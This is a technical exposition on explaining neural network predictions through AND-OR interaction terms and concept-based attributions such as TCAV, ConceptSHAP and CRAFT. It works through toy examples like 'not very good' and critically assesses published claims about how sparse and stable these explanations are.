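### One OR term instead of seven AND terms

Suppose a review contains the words "boring", "dull" and "tedious". Any one of them lowers the score by 2, and the others then make no further difference. A single OR term with an effect of −2 describes this completely. With AND terms, we need seven:

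| Terms | Effect of each |
| --- | --- |
| three single words | −2 |
| three pairs | +2 |
| all three words | −2 |

With one word unmasked, the sum is −2. With two, it is −2 − 2 + 2 = −2, and with three, −6 + 6 − 2 = −2. The list is exact, but it gives pairs of insults a positive effect only because the single-word terms count the same criticism twice. Ten interchangeable words would require 1,023 AND terms, each equal to 2 or −2, but still only one OR term.

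OR terms also help distinguish redundancy from opposition, which a negative pair score can't do. In the earlier example, "great" and "superb" score 2 each and 2 together, so one OR term of 2 replaces AND effects of 2, 2 and −2. "Hardly good" doesn't reduce to a single term, because "good" scores 2 alone and "hardly" scores 0.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that an OR term is a kind of AND term. The output changes by 2 when "boring", "dull" and "tedious" are all masked, which is an AND condition on the masks. A list with both kinds of term can therefore describe some effects as changes from the fully masked input and others as changes from the full input.

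### Extracting the list

The analyst first chooses about ten features, because the method runs the network on every masked input. For film reviews, Chen, Lou and colleagues discard words with no clear bearing on sentiment and, if more than ten remain, pick ten of them at random. For image networks, Zhang, Ren and Lou divide an early feature map into 25 blocks and use the ten with the highest average activation. For language models, they select meaningful phrases by hand.

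All other features stay unmasked as a fixed background, which can change the effects of the terms. If "very" is in the background, "not" still has an effect of −1, but the effect of "good" changes from 2 to 4 and that of the pair from −3 to −4.5. Both changes come from "very", which no longer appears in the list. Chen, Lou and colleagues therefore say that the result covers only the logic among the selected features.

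The next step is to run the model on every combination of masked features, which takes 1,024 calls for ten features. The output is usually the log odds of the correct class or of the next word. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 to 50 seconds per input for language models. Twenty features would take more than a million calls, but other methods can search for the large terms without running every combination.

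The third step is the split. Each masked input T gets an adjustable offset γ_T:

v_and(T) = ½v(T) + γ_T and v_or(T) = ½v(T) − γ_T.

Whatever the offsets are, the two parts add up to v(T). The program computes the AND effects from the first part and the OR effects from the second, and then adjusts the offsets to minimise

Σ_S |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)|.

This loss is the kind of penalty used in the lasso, a regression method that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. Counting the non-zero terms would measure the list's length more directly, but the count is much harder to minimise. Li and Zhang usually start with all offsets at zero. For "not very good", this halves every effect in the table above, giving twelve non-zero terms with a total of 12. The minimum total is 9.5, which the five AND terms reach.

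The program may also change each output slightly if that shortens the list, but universal matching is then only approximate. Li and Zhang suggest limiting each change to 5% of |v(N) − v(∅)|, which would be 0.075 for our phrase. Chen, Lou and colleagues use 2%, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues use 1%.

Finally, the analyst discards the small terms. Chen, Lou and colleagues keep those above 5% of the largest effect, while Zhang, Ren and Lou keep those above the permitted error. The group typically reports that 50 to 150 terms remain per input (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*). In one of their examples, a language model continues a text about electromagnetic induction, and the words "create", "magnetic" and "around" together add 1.88 to the log odds of "conductors".

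### Noise in the larger terms

The allowance for error is there partly because small disturbances in the outputs can become large ones in the effects. An AND effect of s features adds and subtracts 2^s outputs. If each output has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the variances add up whatever the signs, so the effect has a variance of 2^s σ². For σ = 0.1:

| Features in the term | Outputs combined | Standard deviation of the effect |
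| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.2 |

Suppose the largest effect is 4, so the cutoff is 0.2. Ten features have 252 subsets of size five. Even if none of these had a real effect, noise would lift about 180 of them above the cutoff in an uncorrected AND list. Shapley values computed from the same outputs would have an error of only about 0.02, because they average marginal contributions instead of adding up terms with alternating signs.

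A network with fixed weights returns the same output for the same input, so the errors don't have to be random in the usual sense. They may come from small changes to the input, from averaging over a limited sample, or from erratic responses to unnatural masked inputs. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, whereas an error shared by all outputs would cancel completely.

Li, Zhang and colleagues gradually removed parameters from two image classifiers and found that accuracy hardly fell until terms with at most three features began to disappear. About half of the larger terms had positive effects and half had negative ones, so they mostly cancelled. They conclude that these larger terms act like noise patterns in the network. But amplified measurement noise would also produce large terms with evenly mixed signs, so the mixed signs alone don't show that the network contains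 such patterns.

### Two lists for the same prediction

With AND terms alone, there is only one exact list. With both kinds there are infinitely many, and the loss doesn't always determine which one to use. For "not very good", the following two lists both reproduce all eight outputs, have five terms each, and reach the minimum total of 9.5:

| Term | First list | Second list |
| --- | --- | --- |
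| not | −1 | −3 |
| good | 2 | none |
| not OR good | none | 2 |
| not AND good | −3 | −1 |
| very AND good | 2 | 2 |
| not AND very AND good | −1.5 | −1.5 |

In the first list, "good" has an effect of its own, and an AND effect of −3 cancels it when "not" is present. In the second, "good" has no effect of its own, "not" has a much stronger effect than in the first, and the AND effect of the two words is only −1. Any weighted average of the two lists is also exact and has the same total. Running the model again on these masked inputs could not settle how strongly "not" and "good" interact.

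Minimising the loss does single out one form in some cases. Chen, Lou and colleagues give the example of a function that adds three AND terms and one OR term, each with an effect of 1. Rewriting the OR term x₄ ∨ x₅ as x₄ + x₅ − x₄x₅ gives six AND terms. The absolute effects then add up to 6 instead of 4, so the original form has the lower loss. But if two words add 1 each and a further 1 when both are present, we can write the function as three AND terms of 1 each, or as an OR term of 1 and an AND term of 2. The second list is shorter, but both have a total of 3 and therefore the same loss.

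To measure the problem on real networks, Chen, Lou and colleagues extracted terms twice from the same BERT model and the same film reviews, starting from different random offsets. They compared the 100 largest terms of each kind:

| Model | AND terms in both lists | OR terms in both lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| smaller BERT | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| larger BERT | 17.8% | 20.9% |

Ten words have 1,024 subsets, so two random selections of 100 subsets would share about 10%. The smaller model's AND terms overlapped hardly more than that. The comparison may exaggerate the disagreement, because a list of 100 can include many small terms whose ranking is nearly arbitrary. However, in the sentence the paper shows, the five largest terms also differed.

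They attribute the difference to separate local minima with similar losses. But each effect is a linear function of the offsets, so the loss is convex and all local minima have the same loss. The runs must either have reached different lists with the same total, as in our example, or have stopped before reaching a minimum. Running the program for longer would solve only the second problem.

### Recovering Shapley values and interaction indices

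The familiar scores don't depend on which list we use. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, prove that

φ_i = Σ_{S∋i} [I_and(S) + I_or(S)] / |S|.

The members of an OR term are interchangeable, like those of an AND term, so they share its effect equally. Each of the three insults gets −2/3, whether we divide the single OR term by three or add up the shares of the AND terms, −2 + 1 + 1 − 2/3. Our two lists also give "not" the same value, −1 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −3 from the first and −3 + 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −3 from the second. For Banzhaf values, the weight 1/2^(|S|−1) replaces 1/|S| for both kinds of term.

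Interaction indices require more care with signs. Two words in an OR term add less together than they do separately, so a positive OR effect makes their interaction negative. For a pair, the Shapley interaction index is

Σ_{T⊇{i,j}} [I_and(T) − I_or(T)] / (|T| − 1).

In the second list, "not" and "good" get −1 − 2 from their own two terms and −0.75 from the three-word term. The sum is −3.75, the same as before. For other indices, the simplest method is to convert the list back into dividends first:

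I(S) = I_and(S) + (−1)^(|S|−1) Σ_{T⊇S} I_or(T).

For "not" and "good", this gives −1 − 2 = −3, the original dividend. The formulas of the last section then apply unchanged.

Even if two exact lists differ, their Shapley values, interaction indices and dividends must agree, so we can still compare those. If the lists are allowed some error, these values may differ slightly. The individual AND and OR effects aren't guaranteed to agree in either case.

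### Choosing among the possible lists

Chen, Lou and colleagues propose resolving the ambiguity by using a second network trained for the same task. They extract the two networks' lists of terms together and change the loss so that, for each set of features, it mainly penalises the larger of the two networks' effects. A term that both networks share then adds little more to the loss than a term that only one of them has. For one input sentence, the two BERT models shared 25 of their 50 largest terms with this method, compared with 16 when the terms were extracted from each network separately.

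Some of that increase occurs because the new loss rewards agreement. The 16 shared terms from the separate extractions are better evidence that the networks have something in common. With the joint method, a network's explanation also depends on which other network the analyst pairs it with. That may be acceptable for finding patterns common to a task, but not for explaining a particular model's decision.

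The same ambiguity affects studies that compare lists over time or between prompts. Qin, Wang and colleagues asked language models multiple-choice questions and made trivial changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the sizeable terms changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In one example, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

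They interpret this as hidden instability in the models. It may be, but a different choice among equally good lists could also change the terms. Noise could contribute too, since it grows fastest in terms with many features, which they found to be the most sensitive. Extracting the terms twice from the same prompt with different starting offsets would show how much of the change comes from the method. Comparing the dividends would remove the ambiguity of the split, but not the noise.

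Using only AND and OR terms is a choice. A rule such as "at least two of these three words" could be a single term if other kinds were allowed, but here it takes four AND terms, with weights of 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple. Zhang, Ren and Lou acknowledge that AND-OR interactions "are not the only possible representation" and that the explanation isn't fully equivalent to the function the network computes. They describe their method as projecting the network's patterns onto a space of interactions. Earlier in the paper, they make the stronger claim that AND and OR interactions can count as the network's "primitive inference patterns". The weaker claim fits the mathematics better, since our two lists for "not very good" give different patterns for the same outputs.

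## Whether a short list of terms is enough

Ten features have 1,023 AND terms. The inversion formula guarantees that these terms reproduce the network's outputs exactly, but not that most of them are small. If the outputs were random, roughly two thirds of the terms would exceed the usual cutoff of 5% of the largest one. So if only 30 or 50 terms are sizeable in a trained network, the algebra alone doesn't explain why. Zhang's group has tried to prove under what conditions the list is short, and has tested whether the same terms recur on other inputs and in other networks.

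### Three conditions for a short list

In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) state three conditions under which they expect few sizeable AND terms. Let ū(m) be the average output over all masked inputs with exactly m features unmasked, minus the output when every feature is masked.

- No very high-order effects: every dividend of more than M features is zero, where M is smaller than the number of features n.
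- Rising averages: ū(m) never falls as m grows.
- No steep fall under masking: for some constant p, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m. With p = 1, half of the features must on average give at least half of the score.

They defend the first condition by arguing that an effect would be an overfitted pattern if masking any one of 100 features made it disappear. The other two conditions describe a classifier that can still recognize partly hidden objects.

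The proof works from the averages to the individual terms. A given group of k features lies inside a random set of m features with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k). If A(k) is the sum of all dividends of order k, then

ū(m) = Σ_k [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] · A(k).

For "not very good", A(1) = 1, A(2) = −1 and A(3) = −1.5. This gives ū(2) = 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which matches the average of the three two-word scores, −1, −2 and 4.

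Setting m′ = 1 in the third condition gives ū(m) ≤ m^p · ū(1), and the second condition gives ū(m) ≥ 0, so every average lies between 0 and n^p · ū(1). The first condition leaves only M unknown totals, and Ren and colleagues show that the averages determine them. They conclude that each total A(k) grows at most like n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction, while the number of possible sets grows like 2^n.

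A small total doesn't yet mean few terms, because large positive and negative effects may cancel. Let η(k) be the size of A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute effects of order k. For the pairs in our phrase, the effects −3, 2 and 0 sum to −1 and their absolute values to 5, so η(2) = 1/5. The number of terms of order k that are at least as large as a cutoff τ is then at most

|A(k)| / (τ · η(k)).

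If the effects of some order cancel almost completely, η(k) is close to zero and the bound becomes very loose.

"Not very good" doesn't satisfy the second condition. Its averages are 1/3, 1/3 and −1.5, or −1/3, −1/3 and 1.5 if we explain the negative class. Both sequences fall at some point. Its list of terms isn't short either, since five of the seven are sizeable.

### The bound on three language models

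Ren and colleagues tested their conditions on three language models from 2022 and 2023, using the first 1,000 sentences of a reading-comprehension dataset. Each model predicted the next word. The features were ten meaningful words in each sentence, which gives 1,024 coalitions per sentence. All other words stayed in place.

| Model | Sentences with rising averages | Sizeable terms, on average | Bound, on average |
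| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 184 |

The constant p was mostly between 0.9 and 1.5. Sentences without rising averages had longer lists, averaging 43 to 80 terms, but still far below 1,023. List lengths also varied widely between sentences. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation was 52, nearly twice the mean.

The choice of sentences probably helped. Ren and colleagues discarded sentences where the model predicted a word such as "the" or "a", and sentences where unmasking all ten words raised the score by less than a set amount. The second filter removed many of the cases where the averages would be least likely to rise.

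The fact that the counts stay below the bound is also less impressive than it looks, because this would be true of any list of numbers. By the definition of η(k), |A(k)|/η(k) is the sum of the absolute effects of order k, so the bound is the total strength of the terms divided by the cutoff τ. No more than that many terms can reach τ. For "not very good", the total is 9.5 and the cutoff is 0.15, so the bound is 63, although there are only seven terms.

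The theorem is useful only if the three conditions keep the total strength small, and with ten features they don't have to. In the experiments M was 9, so the first condition excluded only the single term with all ten features. Consider an invented network whose output depends only on how many of ten features are unmasked:

| Features unmasked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
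| Output | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.3 | 5.25 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The network meets all three conditions: the averages rise, the ten-feature dividend is zero, and a p of 1.26 satisfies the third. Yet 647 of the 1,023 terms exceed 5% of the largest. Each set of eight features, for example, has a dividend of 7. If the outputs for four and five features were 4 and 5, there would be only ten terms, one for each feature. The theorem still holds for this network, but only because δ is about 1.5, and the three conditions don't require δ to be small.

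In practice the extraction program would find the short list in this example, because in these experiments it could change each output by up to 4% of the full score. Here that is 0.4, which is enough to turn 4.3 and 5.25 into 4 and 5. The short lists in the table above therefore describe the network's outputs after the program has smoothed out small irregularities. This is sensible, but it means the lists match the original outputs only to within a few percent.

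### A version with a tolerance

The newer theorem by Zhang and colleagues, from August 2026, makes this tolerance explicit and covers OR terms as well. It requires two properties of the average outputs. They must rise with the number of unmasked features, as before, and they must do so smoothly:

|ū(k+2) − 2ū(k+1) + ū(k)| ≤ C/n,

where C is a constant. In words, the average gain from unmasking one more feature must be close to the gain from the feature before it. The list then has to match every output to within an error ε, and the number of terms larger than ε is at most W/(η·ε). W is the smallest sum of the absolute order totals that still matches all the averages to within ε, and η is again the share of the effects that survives cancellation, now taken over all orders together.

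Zhang and colleagues estimated W by simulation rather than deriving a general formula. For each combination of n, C and ε, they drew 10,000 random sequences of averages that met both criteria and reported the 95th percentile of W. They also measured η rather than deriving it. It exceeded 0.1 for 96.6% of the language model samples (mean 0.376) and 86.9% of the image network samples (mean 0.247).

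If the full score is 1 and ε is 0.02, W must be at least about 1. The bound is then at least about 130 terms when η is 0.376 and about 500 when η is 0.1, out of roughly 2,000 possible terms. The theorem implies that very long lists are unlikely, but not that lists will be as short as those the group found.

The lists came from four image networks, a set of language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes. The average number of sizeable terms ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, and larger models didn't have clearly longer or shorter lists. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the 100 largest terms per input, added a constant, and predicted the outputs on all masked inputs. The predictions explained 99.7% of the variance in the outputs.

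Using a hundred coefficients to describe 1,024 outputs is a real reduction. If the outputs were random, even the best 100 of 1,024 uncorrelated terms would explain a little under half of the variance. But outputs that change smoothly are easy to fit in many ways, so a model with ten single features and 45 pairs, which has only 55 coefficients, would be a natural comparison. R² can also be high when a term is missing. For "not very good", the best fit with single words and pairs has an R² of 0.990, although it leaves out the three-word effect of −1.5, which is half the size of the largest term.

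### Tasks with long lists

Some functions violate the conditions badly. Ren and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether a sequence of ten binary digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The network classified all 1,000 training sequences correctly, and p was between 9.9 and 19.7.

The reason is that the number of non-zero dividends can depend on how the input is masked. Suppose the input is ten 1s, and the output is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 otherwise. If masking replaces a digit with 0, each single digit has a dividend of 1, each pair −2, each triple 4, and so on up to −512 for all ten, so all 1,023 terms are non-zero. If masking instead replaces a digit with a coin flip, as in the three-input example in the first section, only the dividend of all ten digits is non-zero.

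The list is also long when the output rises and falls periodically, such as the sine of the sum of the unmasked features, or contains random noise, which the alternating sums amplify. A network that recognises sky from any one of many blue patches has a long list too, unless OR terms are allowed.

Ren and colleagues consider odd-or-even tasks untypical of classification. That is reasonable for photographs, but language models also do arithmetic and check computer code, where changing one character can reverse the answer. Even a simple rule whose output never falls as features are added can have a long list of terms. For example, "at least five of these ten features are present" has 638 non-zero AND terms. This rule breaks the third condition because the presence of one feature alone does not change the output.

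### The same terms on other inputs

Even a short list can contain different terms for every input. To check whether the same terms recur, Li and Zhang needed features that correspond across inputs, so they divided every motorbike in a dataset of 3D shapes into the same parts, such as the seat, the light and the front wheel.

They then collected the most frequent sizeable terms of each class in a dictionary. Dictionaries of 30 to 100 terms usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the sizeable terms on an input. On average, more than 80% of a term's sizeable effects within a class had the same sign.

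Zhang and colleagues reported similar results in 2026, using images divided into nine parts. A dictionary of 100 terms covered 83.0% of the sizeable terms for 50 faces with glasses and 68.7% for 100 motorbikes. Nine features have about 1,000 AND and OR terms, so 100 terms chosen at random would cover about 10%. The same images seem to have been used to build the dictionary and to test it, which tends to raise coverage.

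In the most informative experiments, the terms stopped recurring. Li and Zhang trained networks to identify a location from the strength of wifi signals, and gave random labels to a growing share of the training examples. As that share grew, the dictionaries covered less and the signs became less consistent. Adding noise to the inputs had the same effect. The algebra is the same in all these networks, so the recurrence must depend on what they learned.

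An untrained network would be a stricter control. People have divided the faces into matching parts, so the same part looks similar from face to face, and even a network with random weights might respond to many of the faces in a similar way. The conditions in both theorems also concern only the outputs, so even an untrained network would satisfy them and have a short list if its output changed smoothly under masking.

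Li and Zhang also found that a network can do well without complex terms. They recoloured a set of bird photographs so that every bird was blue and every background patch red. Networks trained on these images had weaker interactions among several patches, apparently because colour was enough to separate the classes.

### The same terms in other networks

If the terms reflect the task, different networks trained for it should share them. Li and Zhang found that between 50% and 95% of one network's sizeable terms were also sizeable in a second network. The share was highest for the largest terms. Random selections of the same size usually overlapped by less than 5%.

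Results for language models are more mixed. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of open models on 20 passages of financial text and 20 from Wikipedia, counting a term as shared if both models had it with the same sign. Depending on the model, an average of 2 to 22 terms were shared and 58 to 78 appeared in only one model. Two random lists of 80 terms would have about three in common, half of them with the same sign, so the lowest counts are close to chance and the highest are far above it.

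Despite these counts, Lou and colleagues attribute 61% to 77% of the score to shared terms when both models are relatively strong. Both results can hold because the percentage compares sums, in which positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose the shared terms add up to 3, and the unshared terms have positive effects totaling 10 and negative effects totaling −9. The shared terms then account for 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the score but only 3 of the 22 units of total strength.

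Whether this is the right way to count depends on what the unshared terms are. Lou and colleagues regard them as noise-like patterns that each model has learned separately. But two extractions from the same BERT model also had little in common, as the last section showed, so some of the unshared terms may come from the extraction. The choice of word to explain also matters. Lou and colleagues used the candidate with the best combined rank in the two models, so they compared explanations where the models largely agreed about the answer.

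Pairs of older or weaker models, such as BERT and Falcon-7B, had lower percentages. Lou and colleagues suggest that stronger models converge on common patterns. Alternatively, stronger models may predict the chosen word more confidently, which would give the low-order terms they share a larger net score.

### Larger terms and overfitting

Shared terms tend to involve few features, and so do terms that generalise to new data. Zhang and colleagues split a set of training images in half and trained one network on each half. They counted a term from the first network as generalisable if it also appeared in the second with the same sign. Measured by strength, more than 70% of the single-feature effects generalised, but only about 33% of the six-feature effects did. Positive effects generalised better than negative ones, at 42.7% against 31.6%.

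They also followed a network through 256 rounds of training. In an early phase, effects involving many features weakened and those involving one or two features grew. Later, as the network began to overfit, the medium- and high-order effects increased again.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, found that this second phase affects only some of the training examples. On those examples, many new high-order terms appeared, and their positive and negative effects largely cancelled. Many of these examples were also hard for the network, but the two groups were not identical. Networks with similar accuracy usually had different sets of such examples, determined mainly by the parameters of their first layers.

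This agrees with the pruning experiments in the last section, where accuracy stayed high until terms with at most three features began to disappear. Li and colleagues also found in those experiments that pruning parts of a network that hardly affected accuracy removed only high-order terms, while pruning sensitive parts removed low-order terms as well.

Extraction probably accounts for some of the difference between low-order and high-order terms. Errors in the outputs affect high-order terms most, so two networks with independent errors would differ most in those terms. There are also ten single features but 210 groups of six, so two lists are more likely to overlap by chance at order 1. Neither problem explains why high-order effects first shrink and then grow during training. That pattern is better evidence that these effects are related to overfitting, although a network that overfits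 may simply respond more erratically to masked inputs.

### Pairs in half-masked inputs

Related work studies how the interaction of two features depends on how many other features are unmasked. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) average the discrete derivative of a pair over all contexts with exactly m other features unmasked. They call m the order of the interaction, although elsewhere in this literature the order is the number of features in a term. For "not" and "good", the average is −3 at m = 0 and −4.5 at m = 1.

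Deng and colleagues measured the average absolute value at each m in image, language, point-cloud and tabular networks. The curve was usually U-shaped. Pairs interacted strongly when almost all or almost none of the other features were masked, but much more weakly when about half were masked. They call this the interaction bottleneck.

Their explanation concerns training. Each step of training changes the parameters a little, and they work out how much of that change comes from the interactions at each m. They assume that the gradients of the discrete derivatives average to zero. The gradients from different contexts then tend to cancel, and there are C(n − 2, m) contexts of size m, most of them in the middle. The strength of the learning signal is proportional to

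(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m).

For 12 features, this falls from 1 at m = 0 (after rescaling) to 0.03 at m = 5, and rises only to 0.09 at m = 10. To match the measured curves, Deng and colleagues replace n with a much smaller effective number of features, so the close match is partly due to fitting.

The U shape may also have a simpler cause, because averaging over many contexts cancels positive and negative values whatever the function is. In a table of independent random outputs for 12 features, the interactions at m = 5 would be about 6% as strong as those at either end. The networks' curves would need to differ from the random table's curve to show a bottleneck specific to training. Deng and colleagues have some evidence of a different kind. By adding terms to the training loss, they could strengthen or weaken the interactions in a chosen range of m. Networks pushed towards small contexts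 generalised better and were more robust, while those pushed towards large contexts fitted the training data better.

The U shape is consistent with the finding that high-order AND terms are weak. The discrete derivative in a large context sums many dividends, so many small terms, or a few low-order ones, can make the derivative large.

### From matching outputs to what the network computes

Papers from Zhang's group often conclude from the short list and the close match that the terms are the patterns the network uses. Lou and colleagues, for example, believe that reproducing so many outputs with so few terms demonstrates faithfulness.

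The match alone can't support this. A program could store the scores for all eight ways of masking "not very good" and look up the right one. It would have the same dividends, including −3 for "not" and "good", as a network that handles negation and intensifiers separately, but no part of it would deal with negation. The dividends describe how the output responds to masking, and many different computations can produce the same responses.

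The lists also cover only a small part of each input. Ren and colleagues tested sentences of at least 30 words, but only ten words in each could be masked. A list of 50 terms for those ten words doesn't fully explain how the model handled the whole sentence.

These experiments also don't show how the lists grow with the number of features. Most of them used nine or ten features, while the theorem by Ren and colleagues is about what happens as that number increases. The 2025 study of overfitted examples cites measured exponents of 0.9 to 1.2, so doubling the number of features should roughly double the number of sizeable terms. Counting the terms for 10, 20 and 40 words of the same text would test this. The test would require a search method that doesn't need every masked input, such as SPEX, but SPEX itself relies on there being few large effects.

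Quanshi Zhang co-wrote every paper discussed in this section, and the studies largely use the same extraction method, the same kind of cutoff and similar ways of choosing features. If one of these choices makes lists look short or terms look stable, it will do so in all the experiments. The group is cautious in places. For example, Ren and colleagues write that it is still "hard to say that the interaction is the ultimate explanation".

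The evidence is stronger for a more modest claim, that the list is a compact summary of how one output depends on a few chosen features. Calling the terms concepts would require evidence from inside the network. If a network uses {not, good} as a unit, disabling the components that handle negation should remove its effect of −3 and leave the effect of 2 for "very" and "good" unchanged.

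## Using concepts inside the network as the units

We have to find the part of a network that handles negation before we can disable it. Internal concepts are candidates for such parts, and once we have a set of them, we can use them as the players instead of the words.

Suppose that, after a few layers, the invented sentiment network represents "not very good" with two directions in its activations, one for praise and one for negation. We run the network on the whole phrase, remove one or both directions from the activations, and let the remaining layers finish:

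| Concepts kept | Output |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| negation | −1 |
| praise | 4 |
| both | −1.5 |

The pair's dividend is −1.5 − (−1) − 4 = −4.5, and the Shapley values are −3.25 for negation and 1.75 for praise. Merging "very" and "good" into one feature gave the same numbers earlier, because in this example the praise direction carries everything the two words contribute. Real networks don't come with a list of such directions, but researchers have several ways of finding them, not all of which use Shapley values for the scores.

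### Concept activation vectors

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which starts from a concept that a person chooses. To study negation, the analyst collects a set of phrases that contain negation and a set of random phrases, runs both through the network up to a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to distinguish their activations. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept. For each input of a class, the analyst calculates whether the class score rises when the activations move slightly along this vector. The TCAV score is the share of these inputs whose class score rises.

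The method takes little computation, about one backward pass per input. Collecting labelled examples takes more effort, and the method can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. A later method, ACE, avoids the labelling by cutting images into segments and clustering their activations.

TCAV scores satisfy few of the Shapley axioms. They don't add up to the output, and a score of zero can mean either that the concept has no effect or that it always lowers the output. Opposite effects can also cancel. In the table, praise raises the output by 4 without negation but lowers it by 0.5 with negation. If the output changes steadily as praise is added, the derivative is positive for plain phrases and negative for negated ones. An even mix of the two then gives praise a TCAV score of 0.5, about the same as a direction with no consistent effect. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues write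 that gradients in vision networks are noisy, and that the noise grows with the distance between the chosen layer and the output.

### ConceptSHAP and the completeness score

A concept can have a high TCAV score and still explain little of what the network does. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues therefore measure whether a whole set of concepts is enough to recover the network's decisions.

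For each part of an input, such as an image patch or ten consecutive words, they take the inner product of the activations with each concept vector and set small values to zero. A small neural network with 500 hidden units tries to rebuild the original activations from these numbers alone, and the later layers of the explained network classify the result. If r is the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness score is

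η(S) = (accuracy using only the concepts in S − r) / (accuracy of the original network − r).

The method learns the concept vectors by maximizing their completeness. Another term in the training loss keeps each vector close to its most similar patches and away from the other vectors. ConceptSHAP then treats the concepts as players and η as the value function.

Take an invented sentiment classifier with an accuracy of 0.9 on a balanced set of reviews, so that guessing gives 0.5:

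| Concepts used | Accuracy | η |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.50 | 0 |
| praise | 0.74 | 0.6 |
| negation | 0.54 | 0.1 |
| both | 0.86 | 0.9 |

Praise adds 0.6 if it joins first and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if it joins second, so its ConceptSHAP score is the average, 0.7. Negation adds 0.1 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second, so its score is 0.2. The two scores add up to the completeness of 0.9. The pair's dividend is 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.2, since knowing that a review contains a negation helps more if we also know whether it contains praise.

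All four Shapley axioms hold because this is an ordinary cooperative game. But the scores measure contributions to accuracy over a dataset, not to the output for one input. Negation has a positive score even though it lowers the output for "not very good".

The value function captures some effects that derivatives can miss. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, the correct label depends on whether an odd number of m independent concepts is present. Any m − 1 of these concepts have a completeness of 0, while all m together have a completeness of 1, so each concept scores 1/m.

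On film reviews, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. To test how each concept affects the prediction, they appended typical fragments of it to the test reviews. The average predicted score was 0.516 for the original reviews and 0.498 when they appended random sentences instead.

| Concept | ConceptSHAP score | Average prediction after appending fragments |
| --- | --- | --- |
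| 1, direct criticism | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2, milder criticism | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3, plot and characters | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4, strong praise | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The second concept has the highest ConceptSHAP score, but the first moves the prediction much further. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second helps with weakly negative reviews, where the first is less useful. This fits the definition, since the score is based on how much a concept improves accuracy, not how far it moves the output. The four scores add up to 0.901, which is 0.069 less than the completeness of all four concepts together. By efficiency, this gap would have to be the completeness of the empty set, unless it comes from errors in estimating η.

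Finding and scoring the concepts took less than 20 minutes on one graphics card for the film reviews, and about three hours for a set of animal photographs. The photographs led to 53 concepts, which have about nine quadrillion subsets. That is too many to evaluate, so the scores for those concepts can only be estimates.

### CRAFT and Sobol indices

CRAFT finds concepts by splitting activations into additive parts. Fel and colleagues take all the images that a network assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, cut crops from them, and record each crop's activations at a chosen layer. These form a matrix A, with one row per crop and no negative entries. They then look for two smaller matrices, also without negative entries, such that

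A ≈ U Wᵀ.

Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. If a concept is hard to interpret, they take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeat the procedure at an earlier layer, which can separate it into sub-concepts. In one example, a network labelled an image of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

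To score a concept, they multiply the amounts in U by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations and run the remaining layers. The score is the total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis:

S_i = E[Var(Y when only the mask of concept i varies)] / Var(Y),

where Y is the output and the average runs over random settings of the other masks. For "not very good", let p and q be the fractions of praise and negation that we keep, and suppose that the output is 4p − q − 4.5pq, which reproduces the first table. Praise alone then accounts for 20% of the variance, negation alone for 69%, and their interaction for 11%. The total Sobol indices are 0.31 for praise and 0.80 for negation.

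These add up to 1.11 because each includes the whole interaction, as occlusion scores do, so the index fails efficiency. It also fails linearity, since doubling the output leaves it unchanged. An unused concept still gets zero, and interchangeable concepts get equal scores. The index has no sign, so it can't show that negation lowers the output.

The number of runs grows roughly in proportion to the number of concepts, 25 in these experiments, and each run uses only the later layers. The factorisation isn't unique, although Fel and colleagues report that it varies little when repeated.

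They tested whether the explanations help people predict a network's decisions on new images. A utility of 1 means that people did as well as those who saw no explanations:

| Task | CRAFT | Best heatmap method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| husky or wolf, with a biased network | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| types of leaves | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| kit fox or red fox | 0.87 | 1.00 |

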